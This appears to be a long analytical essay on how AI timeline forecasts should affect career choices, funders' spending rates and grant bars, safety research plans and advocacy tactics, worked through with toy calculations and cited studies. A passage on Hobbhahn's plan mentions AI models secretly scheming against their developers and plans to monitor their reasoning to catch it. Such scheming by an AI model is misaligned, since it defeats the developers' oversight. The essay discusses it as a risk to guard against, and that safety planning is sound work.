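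Some choices stay the same even if the leverage multiplier is far off. *Timelines to what?* gives the example of a person who could take a policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036. Without the adjustment for leverage, the job reaches 60% of the important decisions. The degree misses the first 15% but makes the person 1.4 times as effective on the other 45%, which is worth 63%, so the degree wins narrowly. With the adjustment, the job wins by 87 to 61. The job would win with any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029, so the person doesn't need to know whether 3 is right.

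High leverage is a reason to prepare for a particular timeline, but not to be careless in doing so. If an effort has three times the usual effect because hardly anyone else is working on the problem, a mistake may also have three times the usual effect. A rushed law that would do 5 units of harm in a crowded field might do 15 in a neglected one, and hardly anyone would be there to correct it.

### Is it easier to switch from fast plans to slow ones?

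In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives another reason to prepare for a short timeline. Someone who does so can change plans if evidence about the pace of AI shows that they have longer, while someone who wrongly plans for a long timeline has no time left to adjust.

Suppose the deadline is either two or eight years away, a fast plan takes two years, and a slow one takes five. Someone who starts with the fast plan will finish it in either case, and if the deadline is eight years away, they will still have six years for the slow one. If they start with the slow plan and the deadline is two years away, they get nothing.

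The argument fails if the slow plan takes seven years, because six years will not be enough. Delaney makes an exception for such work, including building a community, where each step depends on the one before and nobody can rush it at the end. People have to start this work now to have the results in eight years, even though they may run out of time.

Switching also requires that the fast plan leave the slow one intact. After two years of urgent experiments, a research team still has its skills and reputation and can move on to deeper questions. But a campaign that uses up its credibility on a desperate push in 2027 will find it much harder to build a broad movement in 2030. Delaney's argument therefore supports doing urgent work first, but counts against urgent work that makes the slow plan harder to carry out.

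Delaney thought the reasons for focusing on short timelines were a bit stronger overall, and suggested acting on the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Greenblatt's forecast, as tlevin reports it, gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Its 30th percentile is around early 2029, two years before the median. Delaney called this rule very simplistic, and it does reduce a distribution to a single date. The rule may be useful for deciding what to start first, but someone deciding whether to accept a harm that falls in 2035 needs the rest of the distribution.

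The choice also depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Delaney reasoned that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, so someone who wants to prevent it should concentrate on that case. But if catastrophe is almost certain, the few futures in which humanity survives may mostly be ones in which AI arrived late. An extreme pessimist who concentrates on those futures may therefore do best to plan for a long wait rather than take the desperate gambles that people often associate with extreme pessimism.

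### How much should slow projects lose?

Ord thinks people should respond to disagreement among experts by adopting a broad distribution over timelines, and his own is very broad. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, but he told Wiblin he could not rule out its arrival in nine months. He added that this much uncertainty does not entitle anyone to pick whichever timeline suits them.

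Ord has used his own books as an example. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to write it, publish it and for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it was too late to write another one, but now thinks he overrated that argument. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

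The discount is larger if short timelines offer more leverage. Suppose a quick project would do the same amount of good on any timeline, before allowing for leverage. If leverage is equal on all timelines, the book has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick project to be worth writing. If leverage is three times as high when AI arrives within five years, the book has to be 1.75 times as good. Many slow projects would still be worth doing, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. But with the same leverage, someone who thinks AI is as likely as not to arrive within five years would need the book to be four times as good.

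Unfinished work may keep some of its value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could help, because people could direct capable AI systems to continue it instead of relying on the AI's own judgement about what to study. This assumes that the systems would pursue the agenda faithfully. The argument also applies better to research, where an AI system can continue a half-finished proof, than to most other slow projects, such as negotiating a treaty, which an AI system cannot use until it is signed.

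### Should timelines change much at all?

Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, is very worried about AI but pays little attention to dates. When an interviewer asked him in late 2025 whether progress was slowing down, he answered, "I'm just not sure it matters" (Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*). His best guess was that large language models alone would plateau, but he said nobody knows how long the next insight will take, so he does not watch the latest models to decide whether humanity is in danger.

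On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* develops this view by comparing AI with the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first one would be ready in six years. The page also cites predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus of when the first "truly general AI" would arrive. The prediction made in 2021 was 2049, the one made in 2022 was 2037, and the one made in 2023 was 2033. The page concludes that humanity has to act while the date is still uncertain, because it may never get a clear warning.

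For some actions this is right. If a halt to AI development would be worth +10 on a short timeline and +3 on a long one, it is a good idea however likely each timeline is. But Soares's reasoning depends on his belief that superhuman AI would be lethal whenever anyone built it. Someone who thinks a halt would do good in 2027 and harm in 2040 faces the same kind of choice as with the campaign worth +10 or −8, and needs to estimate how likely a short timeline is.

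Even then, arguing about the forecast may not be worth much. Suppose that person gives equal weight to a forecaster who says 30% and another who says 50%. Their own probability is 40%, so they turn the campaign down. They have a 50% chance of learning that the second forecaster was right, in which case they would run the campaign for an expected gain of 1. Settling the dispute is therefore worth only 0.5, although the campaign could gain 10 or lose 8. The value is low because a small change in the forecast alters the decision only near the break-even point, where a wrong decision loses little.

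Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US and thinks people already know enough about timelines, has seen the opposite mistake. She described people who drop a promising project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. Suppose the original project would do 2 units of good in its first year, 4 in its second and 8 in its third, while a faster one would do 4 every year. Someone certain that AI will arrive in exactly two years will prefer the faster project, because it would do 8 units of good in that time and the original would do 6.

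If the deadline arrives at a constant rate and the expected time left is two years, the faster project does barely more expected good over three years, 4.8 to 4.5, counting only the years completed before the deadline. If finding it takes six months, its total falls to 3.6, and the person should stay with the original project. Timelines still matter, because with an expected half a year left, a faster project that needed no search would be well ahead, at 0.62 to 0.36. But a six-month search cancels that advantage however little time is left, because the faster project then does no more good than the original in any of the three years.

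The claim that timelines barely matter was also more plausible a few years ago. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (August 2022), johnswentworth argued that the difference between 10 years and 100 should hardly affect alignment research. In the discussion that followed, johnswentworth made an exception for a real chance of rapid AI progress within about 18 months, and agreed that a five-year uncertainty would also matter if the best idea took five years to put into practice. Lifland and colleagues now give at least a 35% chance of top-expert AI in little more than a year, so the 18-month exception applies for anyone who takes their forecast seriously.

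### One person and a whole community

When timelines are broadly uncertain, Ord recommends that individuals specialise while the community maintains a portfolio of projects that produce benefits at different times. He thinks it is fine for someone to choose a particular horizon, but a mistake to act as though it were certain and let everyone else choose the same one.

One person cannot spread their effort across many timelines. Someone who splits their week equally among five will probably do none of the work well, and some choices, such as whether to take a degree, cannot be split at all. A community can divide its work among timelines, and has good reason to, because the tenth person on a problem usually adds less than the first.

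Suppose a community has 100 people, there is a 30% chance that AI arrives early, and each doubling of the number of people preparing for a timeline does the same amount of good if that timeline occurs. The community then does the most good in expectation by dividing people in proportion to the probabilities, with 30 preparing for an early arrival and 70 for a late one. If each doubling does three times as much good on the early timeline, the proportions become 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for early and 0.7 for late, and the best split is about 56 to 44.

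If all 100 people worked out those weights alone and picked the larger one, they would all prepare for an early arrival. Nobody would be ready if AI came late, even though no one had misjudged the probabilities. Each person needs to know what the others are doing as well as when AI is likely to arrive. If 80 people were already preparing for an early arrival and 20 for a late one, the next person would do about three times as much good by joining the 20 as by joining the 80.

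Nobody seems to have measured the actual split, though Delaney suggested that someone should. Ord suspects that people in AI safety may already lean too far towards early arrival, though he thinks governments don't prepare for it enough. But tlevin doubts that the field is far from the split that the 44% weighting implies.

People should also divide the work according to what they can do. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI developers and officials in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. The same applies to countries. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if only two years remain but might be the most important project of all if there are ten.

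This partly supports Campos's advice that a small organisation should pick a year and plan for it. The organisation doesn't need to expect AGI in that year, provided that others are preparing for different ones. But it should still take into account the harm its work could do if AGI arrives in a year that others are planning for. At a 40% chance of AGI before 2030, the campaign worth +10 if AGI arrives by then and −8 if it doesn't still loses 0.8 on average, however well the community has divided its work. If AGI comes late, the people who were preparing for 2040 will have to deal with the damage.

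## Should funders and organisations lower their bar?

The funder in Campos and Ace's example has good founders now and hopes for ideal ones in two years. Suppose the available team would do 70% as much good each year as an ideal team. If T years remain before the deadline, the available team will do 0.7T units of good and the ideal team, which starts two years later, will do T − 2. Starting now is better when

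0.7T > T − 2, which means T < 6.7 years

With ten years left, the funder should wait for the ideal team, which would do 8 units of good while the available team would do 7. With five years left, the available team would do more good (3.5 units versus 3), as it would with three years left (2.1 versus 1). Campos and Ace put the dividing line at 2030, about seven years after they wrote, which is close to the break-even point in this example.

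Starting now is better than waiting if fewer years are left than the break-even point, which is the length of the wait divided by the shortfall in quality. The table gives break-even points in years.

| Quality of the available team | Ideal team in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A funder who thinks the available team is 90% as good as the ideal one should therefore back it rather than wait two years, even on fairly long timelines.

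These figures treat the deadline as a known date. If its chance of arriving stays constant over time instead, the 70% team should start now when the expected time left is below 5.6 years. Waiting can be better if the distribution has a long tail, even when a short timeline is more likely. Someone who gives a 60% chance to three years and 40% to twenty expects 6.9 units of good from starting now and 7.8 from waiting, because the longer timeline contains many more years of work. If leverage is three times as high on the short timeline, the expected good is 9.4 units from starting now and 9.0 from waiting.

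### What the calculation leaves out

The ideal founders may never turn up. If ten years remain and the available team would still be willing to start after a failed two-year search, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of finding the ideal team is above 58%.

The funder may also be able to start with the available team and replace it later. With ten years left, two years of the available team followed by eight of the ideal one would do 9.4 units of good, more than either team alone. But a weak organisation can keep a better one from forming, because it hires the few suitable staff, other funders assume the problem is covered, and stronger founders look elsewhere. With ten years left, starting now does more expected good than waiting if the chance of replacing the team after two years is above 42%. With twenty years left, that chance has to be above 74%. A funder can make replacement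 more likely by limiting the grant to two years and announcing at the start that other teams will then be able to take over.

The answer changes more if the weaker team does harm. Suppose launching it does one-off damage equal to a year of the ideal team's work, perhaps by embarrassing the field in front of officials. Starting now is the best choice only if between 1.4 and 3.3 years remain. The funder should wait if there is more time, and do nothing if there is less, because the weaker team couldn't do enough good to make up for the damage.

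New organisations also need time to hire and start working well. If that takes a year and only a year remains, no new team will achieve anything. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months. He recommends that they press AI companies and the Californian government for a pause or much slower development, and lobby in Washington if a major incident occurs. A funder who agrees with him has little reason to compare founders and should look for people who can already do this work.

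### How fast to spend a fund

A funder also has to decide how much money to spend this year and how much to invest for later. Michael Dickens, who writes about the timing of philanthropy, built a simple model of this choice in 2021. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on AI safety research and invests the rest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the leftover money does further good, but otherwise everyone dies.

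Spending early protects against an early AGI, while saving pays for more research in total and leaves more money at the end. In Dickens's model, if the median date for AGI is ten years away, the best spending rate is 5% of the fund a year for the first decade. If the median is about 30 years away, the best rate peaks at 3% a year. If it is 100 years away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. These rates are low partly because Dickens gave leftover money a value. In an earlier version that counted only survival, the best rates were much higher, and in some conditions the best choice was to spend the whole fund at once.

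*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model. Its funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Each year the funder buys research and influence over AI development. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling the research budget adds 23% to a year's progress, and doubling spending on influence adds 15%. Influence also fades by half in under three years and becomes more expensive as competitors arrive.

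Research and influence together make the world better prepared. As preparedness grows, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer searched for the spending schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and the last term allows for other catastrophes at 2% a year. The table shows roughly what share of the fund they recommended spending each year until 2030.

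| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI in 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer's figures for the last two entries vary from place to place, between 5% and 9%. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

In the table, a harder problem favours saving if AGI is far off and faster spending if it is near. A small effort on a hard problem achieves little, so a funder with time should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is near, there is no time to save. Weaker diminishing returns and faster growth of the fund also favour faster spending. A fund growing by 20% a year can spend a larger share without shrinking than one growing more slowly.

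The best spending schedule was usually only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment returns, which would raise a 20% chance of success to between 21% and 23%. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. He had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, but sometimes no longer than that. The estimate of available money included the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after the post appeared.

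A second model covers people, skills and trust, which an organisation can build up or use up. With a median AGI date of 2030, Cook and Corlouer recommended using 5% to 10% of this stock each year on work that helps immediately but soon becomes outdated. With later medians, the figure was at most about 3%. The model put the heaviest effort after the most likely date for AGI, and one reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether such an odd result refuted the model. The late peak follows from the assumption that the stock grows by 20% to 40% a year, so waiting makes a later push much larger.

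### Spending when the deadline is close

Both models predate the current forecasts. Dickens's funder decides once a decade, and the shortest timeline in Cook and Corlouer's main results had a median eight years away. A simpler calculation gives an idea of what happens when the deadline is closer. Suppose it arrives at a constant rate λ, the good done is proportional to the research completed by then, and leftover money is worthless. If investments grow at a rate g and spending x a year produces research at a rate of x^η, the funder should spend the remaining fund at a constant yearly rate of

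(λ − ηg)/(1 − η)

With Cook and Corlouer's value of 0.3 for η and growth of 8.5%, the funder should spend 11% of the fund in the first year if it expects to have ten years left, 23% if it expects five, 51% if it expects two and 78% if it expects one. Even if it expects only one year, it should keep some money back, because the deadline may come later than expected and money spent in a rush buys less.

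*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar advantage in early spending when an AI developer is allocating computing power rather than grants. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. Committing it before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside in the model, unless that research also makes AI more capable. These results come from assumptions about how safety research works, not measurements, but they count against waiting merely to learn which research will succeed.

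The strongest reason to save money if timelines are short is that it might buy far more once AI can do the research. Cook and Corlouer assumed the reverse. In their model, doubling research spending in the last months before AGI adds less than 4% to what researchers achieve. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor discuss why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself. If they are right, a funder should keep a reserve for that period. The reserve would be useless if developers kept their best systems to themselves, or if nobody could tell whether the systems' safety research was sound.

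### Spending faster and choosing worse

Short timelines are a reason for funders to spend faster, which means funding projects further down their lists. They are not a reason to back a weaker project when the same money could go to a better one at the same time, unless finding the better project would take too long.

Because returns diminish, a larger yearly budget reaches weaker projects. Using Cook and Corlouer's figure for research, a funder that triples its budget gets 39% more research, and its last dollar does only 46% as much good as the last dollar of the old budget. If the number of good projects also triples, the weakest project funded need not be any worse.

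How far the bar should fall depends on what the money would do if the funder kept it. A dollar invested for a year grows to about $1.085, but it helps only if the deadline hasn't arrived. A grant today is therefore worth making if it does at least this share of the good, per dollar, of the grant the funder would otherwise make next year:

| Expected time left | Lowest worthwhile grant today |
|---|---|
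| 10 years | 98% |
| 2 years | 66% |
| 6 months | 15% |

A funder with a two-year timeline can accept noticeably weaker projects but, as in the search models, never one that does harm on average.

Expecting other donors to arrive also lowers the bar. If new money means that next year's weakest grant will do only half as much good per dollar, the two-year threshold falls from 66% to 33%. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

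That money may not last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that major safety funders have much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in that world. But a crash would probably accompany slower AI progress, which would leave years to use the money. AI shares are therefore a poor way to save for long timelines, and a funder who wants to prepare for them should move some savings into other assets.

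### What funders say they have changed

Coefficient Giving, a large American funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It says it is going faster because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before new donors arrive.

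Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and removed some steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. But it still expects to refuse many proposals, including good ones, and says most of its work would be worth doing even if AI timelines are long. It does not say that it now accepts lower quality, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

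*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by a funder's staff member in spring 2026, says that some organisations could do good with more money, but not enough to meet the funder's bar for return on investment. The bar was therefore still well above zero. The post says the shortage is of people who can assess grants, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A hiring notice from Coefficient Giving (2026) also reports more promising opportunities than staff can evaluate.

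A commenter doubted this and named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who give away millions after investigating for a month or two. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if quick assessment works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't. The staff member replied that some of the five might be waiting for review or seeking other donors, and that creating new organisations takes much more time than answering applications. This reply explains the shortage of staff for new projects better than it explains why money would go unspent when known groups could use it.

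Whether shorter investigations are worthwhile depends on the value of unspent money. Suppose a grantmaker can thoroughly investigate ten grants a year that do 1 unit of good each, or make twenty after shorter investigations that do 0.7 each. The twenty grants do 14 units of good instead of 10, but the thorough approach leaves enough money for ten more grants. If there will be enough staff to investigate those thoroughly next year, the thorough approach does more good whenever the expected time left is more than about a year. If there won't be, shorter investigations do more good on any timeline.

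Another commenter said Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted public reflection on what had gone wrong. The grant shows that safety funding can do worse than waste money, because it may help build an organisation whose later actions the funder regrets. It isn't evidence that haste leads to bad grants, since the funder made it in 2017, long before it sped up its grantmaking.

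Coefficient Giving has also tried to shorten the wait for good founders. It identifies organisations it thinks should exist and recruits people to start them, and it closed an open call for proposals to free staff for this. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders of ambitious safety projects to get in touch. If active recruitment cuts the wait for an ideal team from two years to six months, the 70% team is the better choice only when less than 1.7 years remain, instead of 6.7. With two years left, the ideal team would do slightly more good (1.5 units compared with 1.4). A funder with short timelines should therefore try recruiting before it settles for weaker founders.

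Other funders advertise speed too. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered grants, mostly between $100,000 and $2 million, with a first application that should take under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a training organisation founded in 2022 began making fast grants in 2026 to new projects and individuals.

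Funders can speed up their giving for reasons other than AI timelines. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving is also speeding up its global health grants, including those for malaria, because it expects other donors to bring much more money. Some of the increase in AI safety grants might therefore have happened even without a change in timelines.

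### Research that is ready and research that is better

Funders and laboratories face a similar choice between research methods. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, imagined a developer that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He assumed no major breakthroughs or large changes in governance, and asked what researchers could do with improved versions of their existing tools.

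His two minimum goals were that the developer keeps its model weights secure and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. His first priorities included keeping models' written reasoning readable and monitoring their reasoning and actions. He also wanted safeguards that hold even if a model is scheming, and much better tests. To keep reasoning readable, he would accept costs twice as high for ordinary uses and up to five times as high where the stakes are greatest. He said the plan had "almost no theoretical grounding".

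The case for such a plan resembles the founder calculation. Suppose existing methods would remove 60% of a risk, while a better method would remove 90% but needs three more years of research. If we expect two years left, the better method has a 22% chance of being ready in time, so it removes 20% of the risk on average. Waiting for it is the better choice only if the expected time left is more than 7.4 years. Forethought also thinks detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines.

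Some researchers have made the same move in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes a "pragmatic" approach that uses simple tools to detect problems such as hidden goals, without first trying to understand the whole model. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun wished his colleagues were more ambitious, and blamed jobs and funding for discouraging them. A commenter, Buck, replied that ambitious interpretability had probably been bad for the field because it took people away from other work. Buck wished its researchers had either become pragmatic earlier or been much more careful in claiming progress.

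One commenter on Hobbhahn's post noted that the plan omits work that could persuade governments to step in. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, mhdempsey called the plan reasonable but almost certainly unrealistic, because companies competing for customers will not devote their best models to safety research. Even a technically ready method achieves nothing if developers won't use it.

Another commenter on *What's the short timeline plan?* raised a harder problem, which is how anyone would know that models' written reasoning reflects the real causes of their actions. Much of the plan depends on that being true. Hobbhahn agreed that common sense was not good enough and that researchers should not leave the question to "shallow investigations and vibes". He suggested comparing how well models do with and without written reasoning, and altering the logic of that reasoning to see whether their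 answers change. He was willing to use less ambitious methods, but still wanted strong evidence that they worked.

Results too unreliable to trust are useless on any timeline, and they do harm if people trust them anyway. The earlier action, with a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of losing 100, has an expected loss of 20, so an actor with no test would not take it. An actor who relies on a test that is no better than a coin toss will take it half the time, for an expected loss of 10.

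## Is rough or rushed advocacy better than waiting?

Campaigners also have to choose between putting out a rough message today and first spending months testing it, training supporters and deciding exactly what to demand. What they lose by hurrying depends on which of these steps they skip.

| Part of the work | What haste saves | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | Hours on every letter, leaflet and speech | Little, if politicians mainly count how many people write |
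| Precision of the demand | Months of drafting and bargaining | Someone else may fill in the details |
| Accuracy | Usually a few hours | Trust, possibly for years |
| Discipline of supporters | Time spent vetting and training them | The movement's reputation and, at worst, people's lives |

### What a campaign can leave rough

PauseAI puts the number of letters ahead of their polish. Its organisers reason that when legislators receive many letters, they care about how many voters took the trouble to write and very little about the prose. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, and the group there now gives newcomers sample emails to work from. If the samples cut the time to half an hour, six hours would produce twelve emails, and a single careful email would have to do twelve times as much good as each quick one to justify the time.

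The organisers also think a movement has to exist before anyone needs it. A shocking incident may make politicians willing to act for only a few weeks, which is too short to recruit and train people. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that rough work is good enough. PauseAI built groups in more than 15 countries in three years on less than $600,000. But its February 2026 march in London drew about 300 people, so it is still far from a mass movement.

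Holly Elmore defended simple demands in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation hosted by jacobjacob. She argued that a slogan such as "Pause AI" can leave out details, such as how long the pause should last and how governments would enforce it, and still be correct. She thought most people would simply take away that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution.

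Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was less comfortable. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. He also disliked mixing the danger from AGI with complaints people could make about any new technology, because opponents can answer whichever argument is weakest and appear to win.

A policy with a 20% chance of doing harm and an 80% chance of helping is still worth supporting unless the harm would be more than four times the gain. Miles's second point is a better warning for campaigners in a hurry, who may be tempted to take up every grievance about AI to win supporters quickly.

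A vague demand also lets other people decide what it means. Some critics fear that AI companies would turn public support for a pause into a law that has an industry body approve research, then use that body to exempt themselves. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a similar worry from the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a mass movement to end up promoting misguided proposals. PauseAI leaves most of the drafting to policy organisations. A campaign can launch its slogan before the details are settled, as long as a good draft is ready by the time legislators want one.

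### Accuracy and failed predictions

Being inaccurate saves hardly any time. Saying that AI *will* outperform top experts by the end of 2027 is no quicker than saying that it *could*. Even on Lifland and colleagues' forecast, the claim that it will could easily turn out to be wrong.

In 2023, when leading scientists and company heads began warning publicly of extinction, some people in the field worried that this success had come too early. They imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought many benefits and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would look foolish and be hard to win back just as the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would keep doing such impressive things that nobody would mock the early warnings. The first group answered that the warnings would look silly if AI was impressive, useful and apparently harmless.

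So far the worriers have been wrong, since Congress has more serious proposals for regulating AI at the end of 2026 than it had in 2023. But the best-known statement of 2023 gave no date that could pass and prove it wrong. Campaigners who now predict superhuman AI by 2027 will soon find out how much a failed prediction hurts their cause. Only someone nearly sure of short timelines can reasonably ignore that harm, as the earlier example of exaggerating to win a vote showed.

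### Urging officials to hurry

Even an accurate warning may not make officials act faster. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert describes talking to someone who wanted to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. Seifert thought this would backfire because policymakers constantly hear from experts who predict disaster within a few years unless governments act on their cause. To cope, policymakers rely on their two to five closest confidants, or on a team of perhaps 15 to 50.

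Seifert thinks many key people are already worried about AI but don't clearly understand the threats and solutions. An outsider gets further by helping an official with the next step, such as winning approval for something next week, than by calling for a treaty. He would press an official he doesn't know well only if he could do without the relationship, and he expects that pressing usually achieves nothing.

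He cites his own experience, and PauseAI's organisers can cite theirs. At their conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, a member of the Parliament told them that she agreed with them but needed more public support. Both accounts can be true, because elected politicians have to think about voters and diplomats mostly don't. A protest outside the building may therefore help a sympathetic politician even if it annoys a diplomat.

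Seifert's approach is slow, which is a problem for anyone with short timelines. If it takes two years to earn an official's trust and the expected time left is two years, an advocate has only a 37% chance of earning it before the deadline. Advocates who have yet to build any trust would probably do better briefing people officials already trust.

### A blunt demand instead of a compromise

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejected the usual advice to be diplomatic. In its 2024 communications strategy, it demands that governments shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes that nothing less will prevent extinction, and it fears that ordinary political bargaining would make a strong law useless. It also thinks that plenty of other groups already offer a milder message, and that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. It accepts that, in the short term,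 some people may ignore it or stop inviting it to meetings.

MIRI's smaller request is that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development later. Preparing one would be useful even to someone who isn't yet convinced that a halt is necessary.

MIRI gave up diplomacy for bluntness, but it tried to keep its message accurate and precise. Although it warned that "the clock is ticking" and a shortage of staff was its main obstacle, it still held out for writers who restrict themselves to valid arguments. It also wanted technical experts to hold its claims to a high standard.

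One commenter put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20% and attributed estimates above 80% to several people at MIRI. He thought a shutdown would probably do harm. A blunt demand has the advantage of making this disagreement easier to see, but it leaves less room to cooperate with people who are only moderately worried.

### Do extreme tactics help or hurt?

Campaigners who think time is short may also consider more disruptive protests. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on how the public reacts to protests that seem harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The experiments had 3,399 participants, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less.

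Sympathisers reacted in much the same way. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam. Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot study of 121 activists, 114 were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally believed it would increase public support. Activists' predictions of public reaction are therefore a poor substitute for testing, and a campaign can test a message on a few hundred people in days.

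A group that loses support may still help its allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about one group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

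In the first experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins or blocked offices, threw blood and entrails over streets and trucks, and sometimes advocated violence. In the second experiment, radical climate activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table gives the average ratings, which are on different scales in the two experiments.

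| | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics made the moderate group look more reasonable by comparison, but the effect was small. In both experiments, support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

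Radical demands reduced support for the first group even more than radical tactics did. Its support fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals, and support for the moderate group did not change significantly in either experiment. If people react to AI campaigns in the same way, a demand as sweeping as MIRI's will make MIRI less popular without making milder groups more popular. MIRI might reply that it wants to convince people who understand the danger, and that popularity won by asking for less would be useless.

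Unlike Feinberg and colleagues, Simpson and colleagues found no damage to the wider cause. This may be because all their participants also read about a moderate group, which gave them a respectable way to support the cause.

### What these experiments leave out

In an experiment, everyone sees the protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objected that this is unrealistic, because radical protests usually get far more media coverage. A protest that persuades each viewer less could therefore still persuade more people in total. But if a protest puts people off, a larger audience loses it more support.

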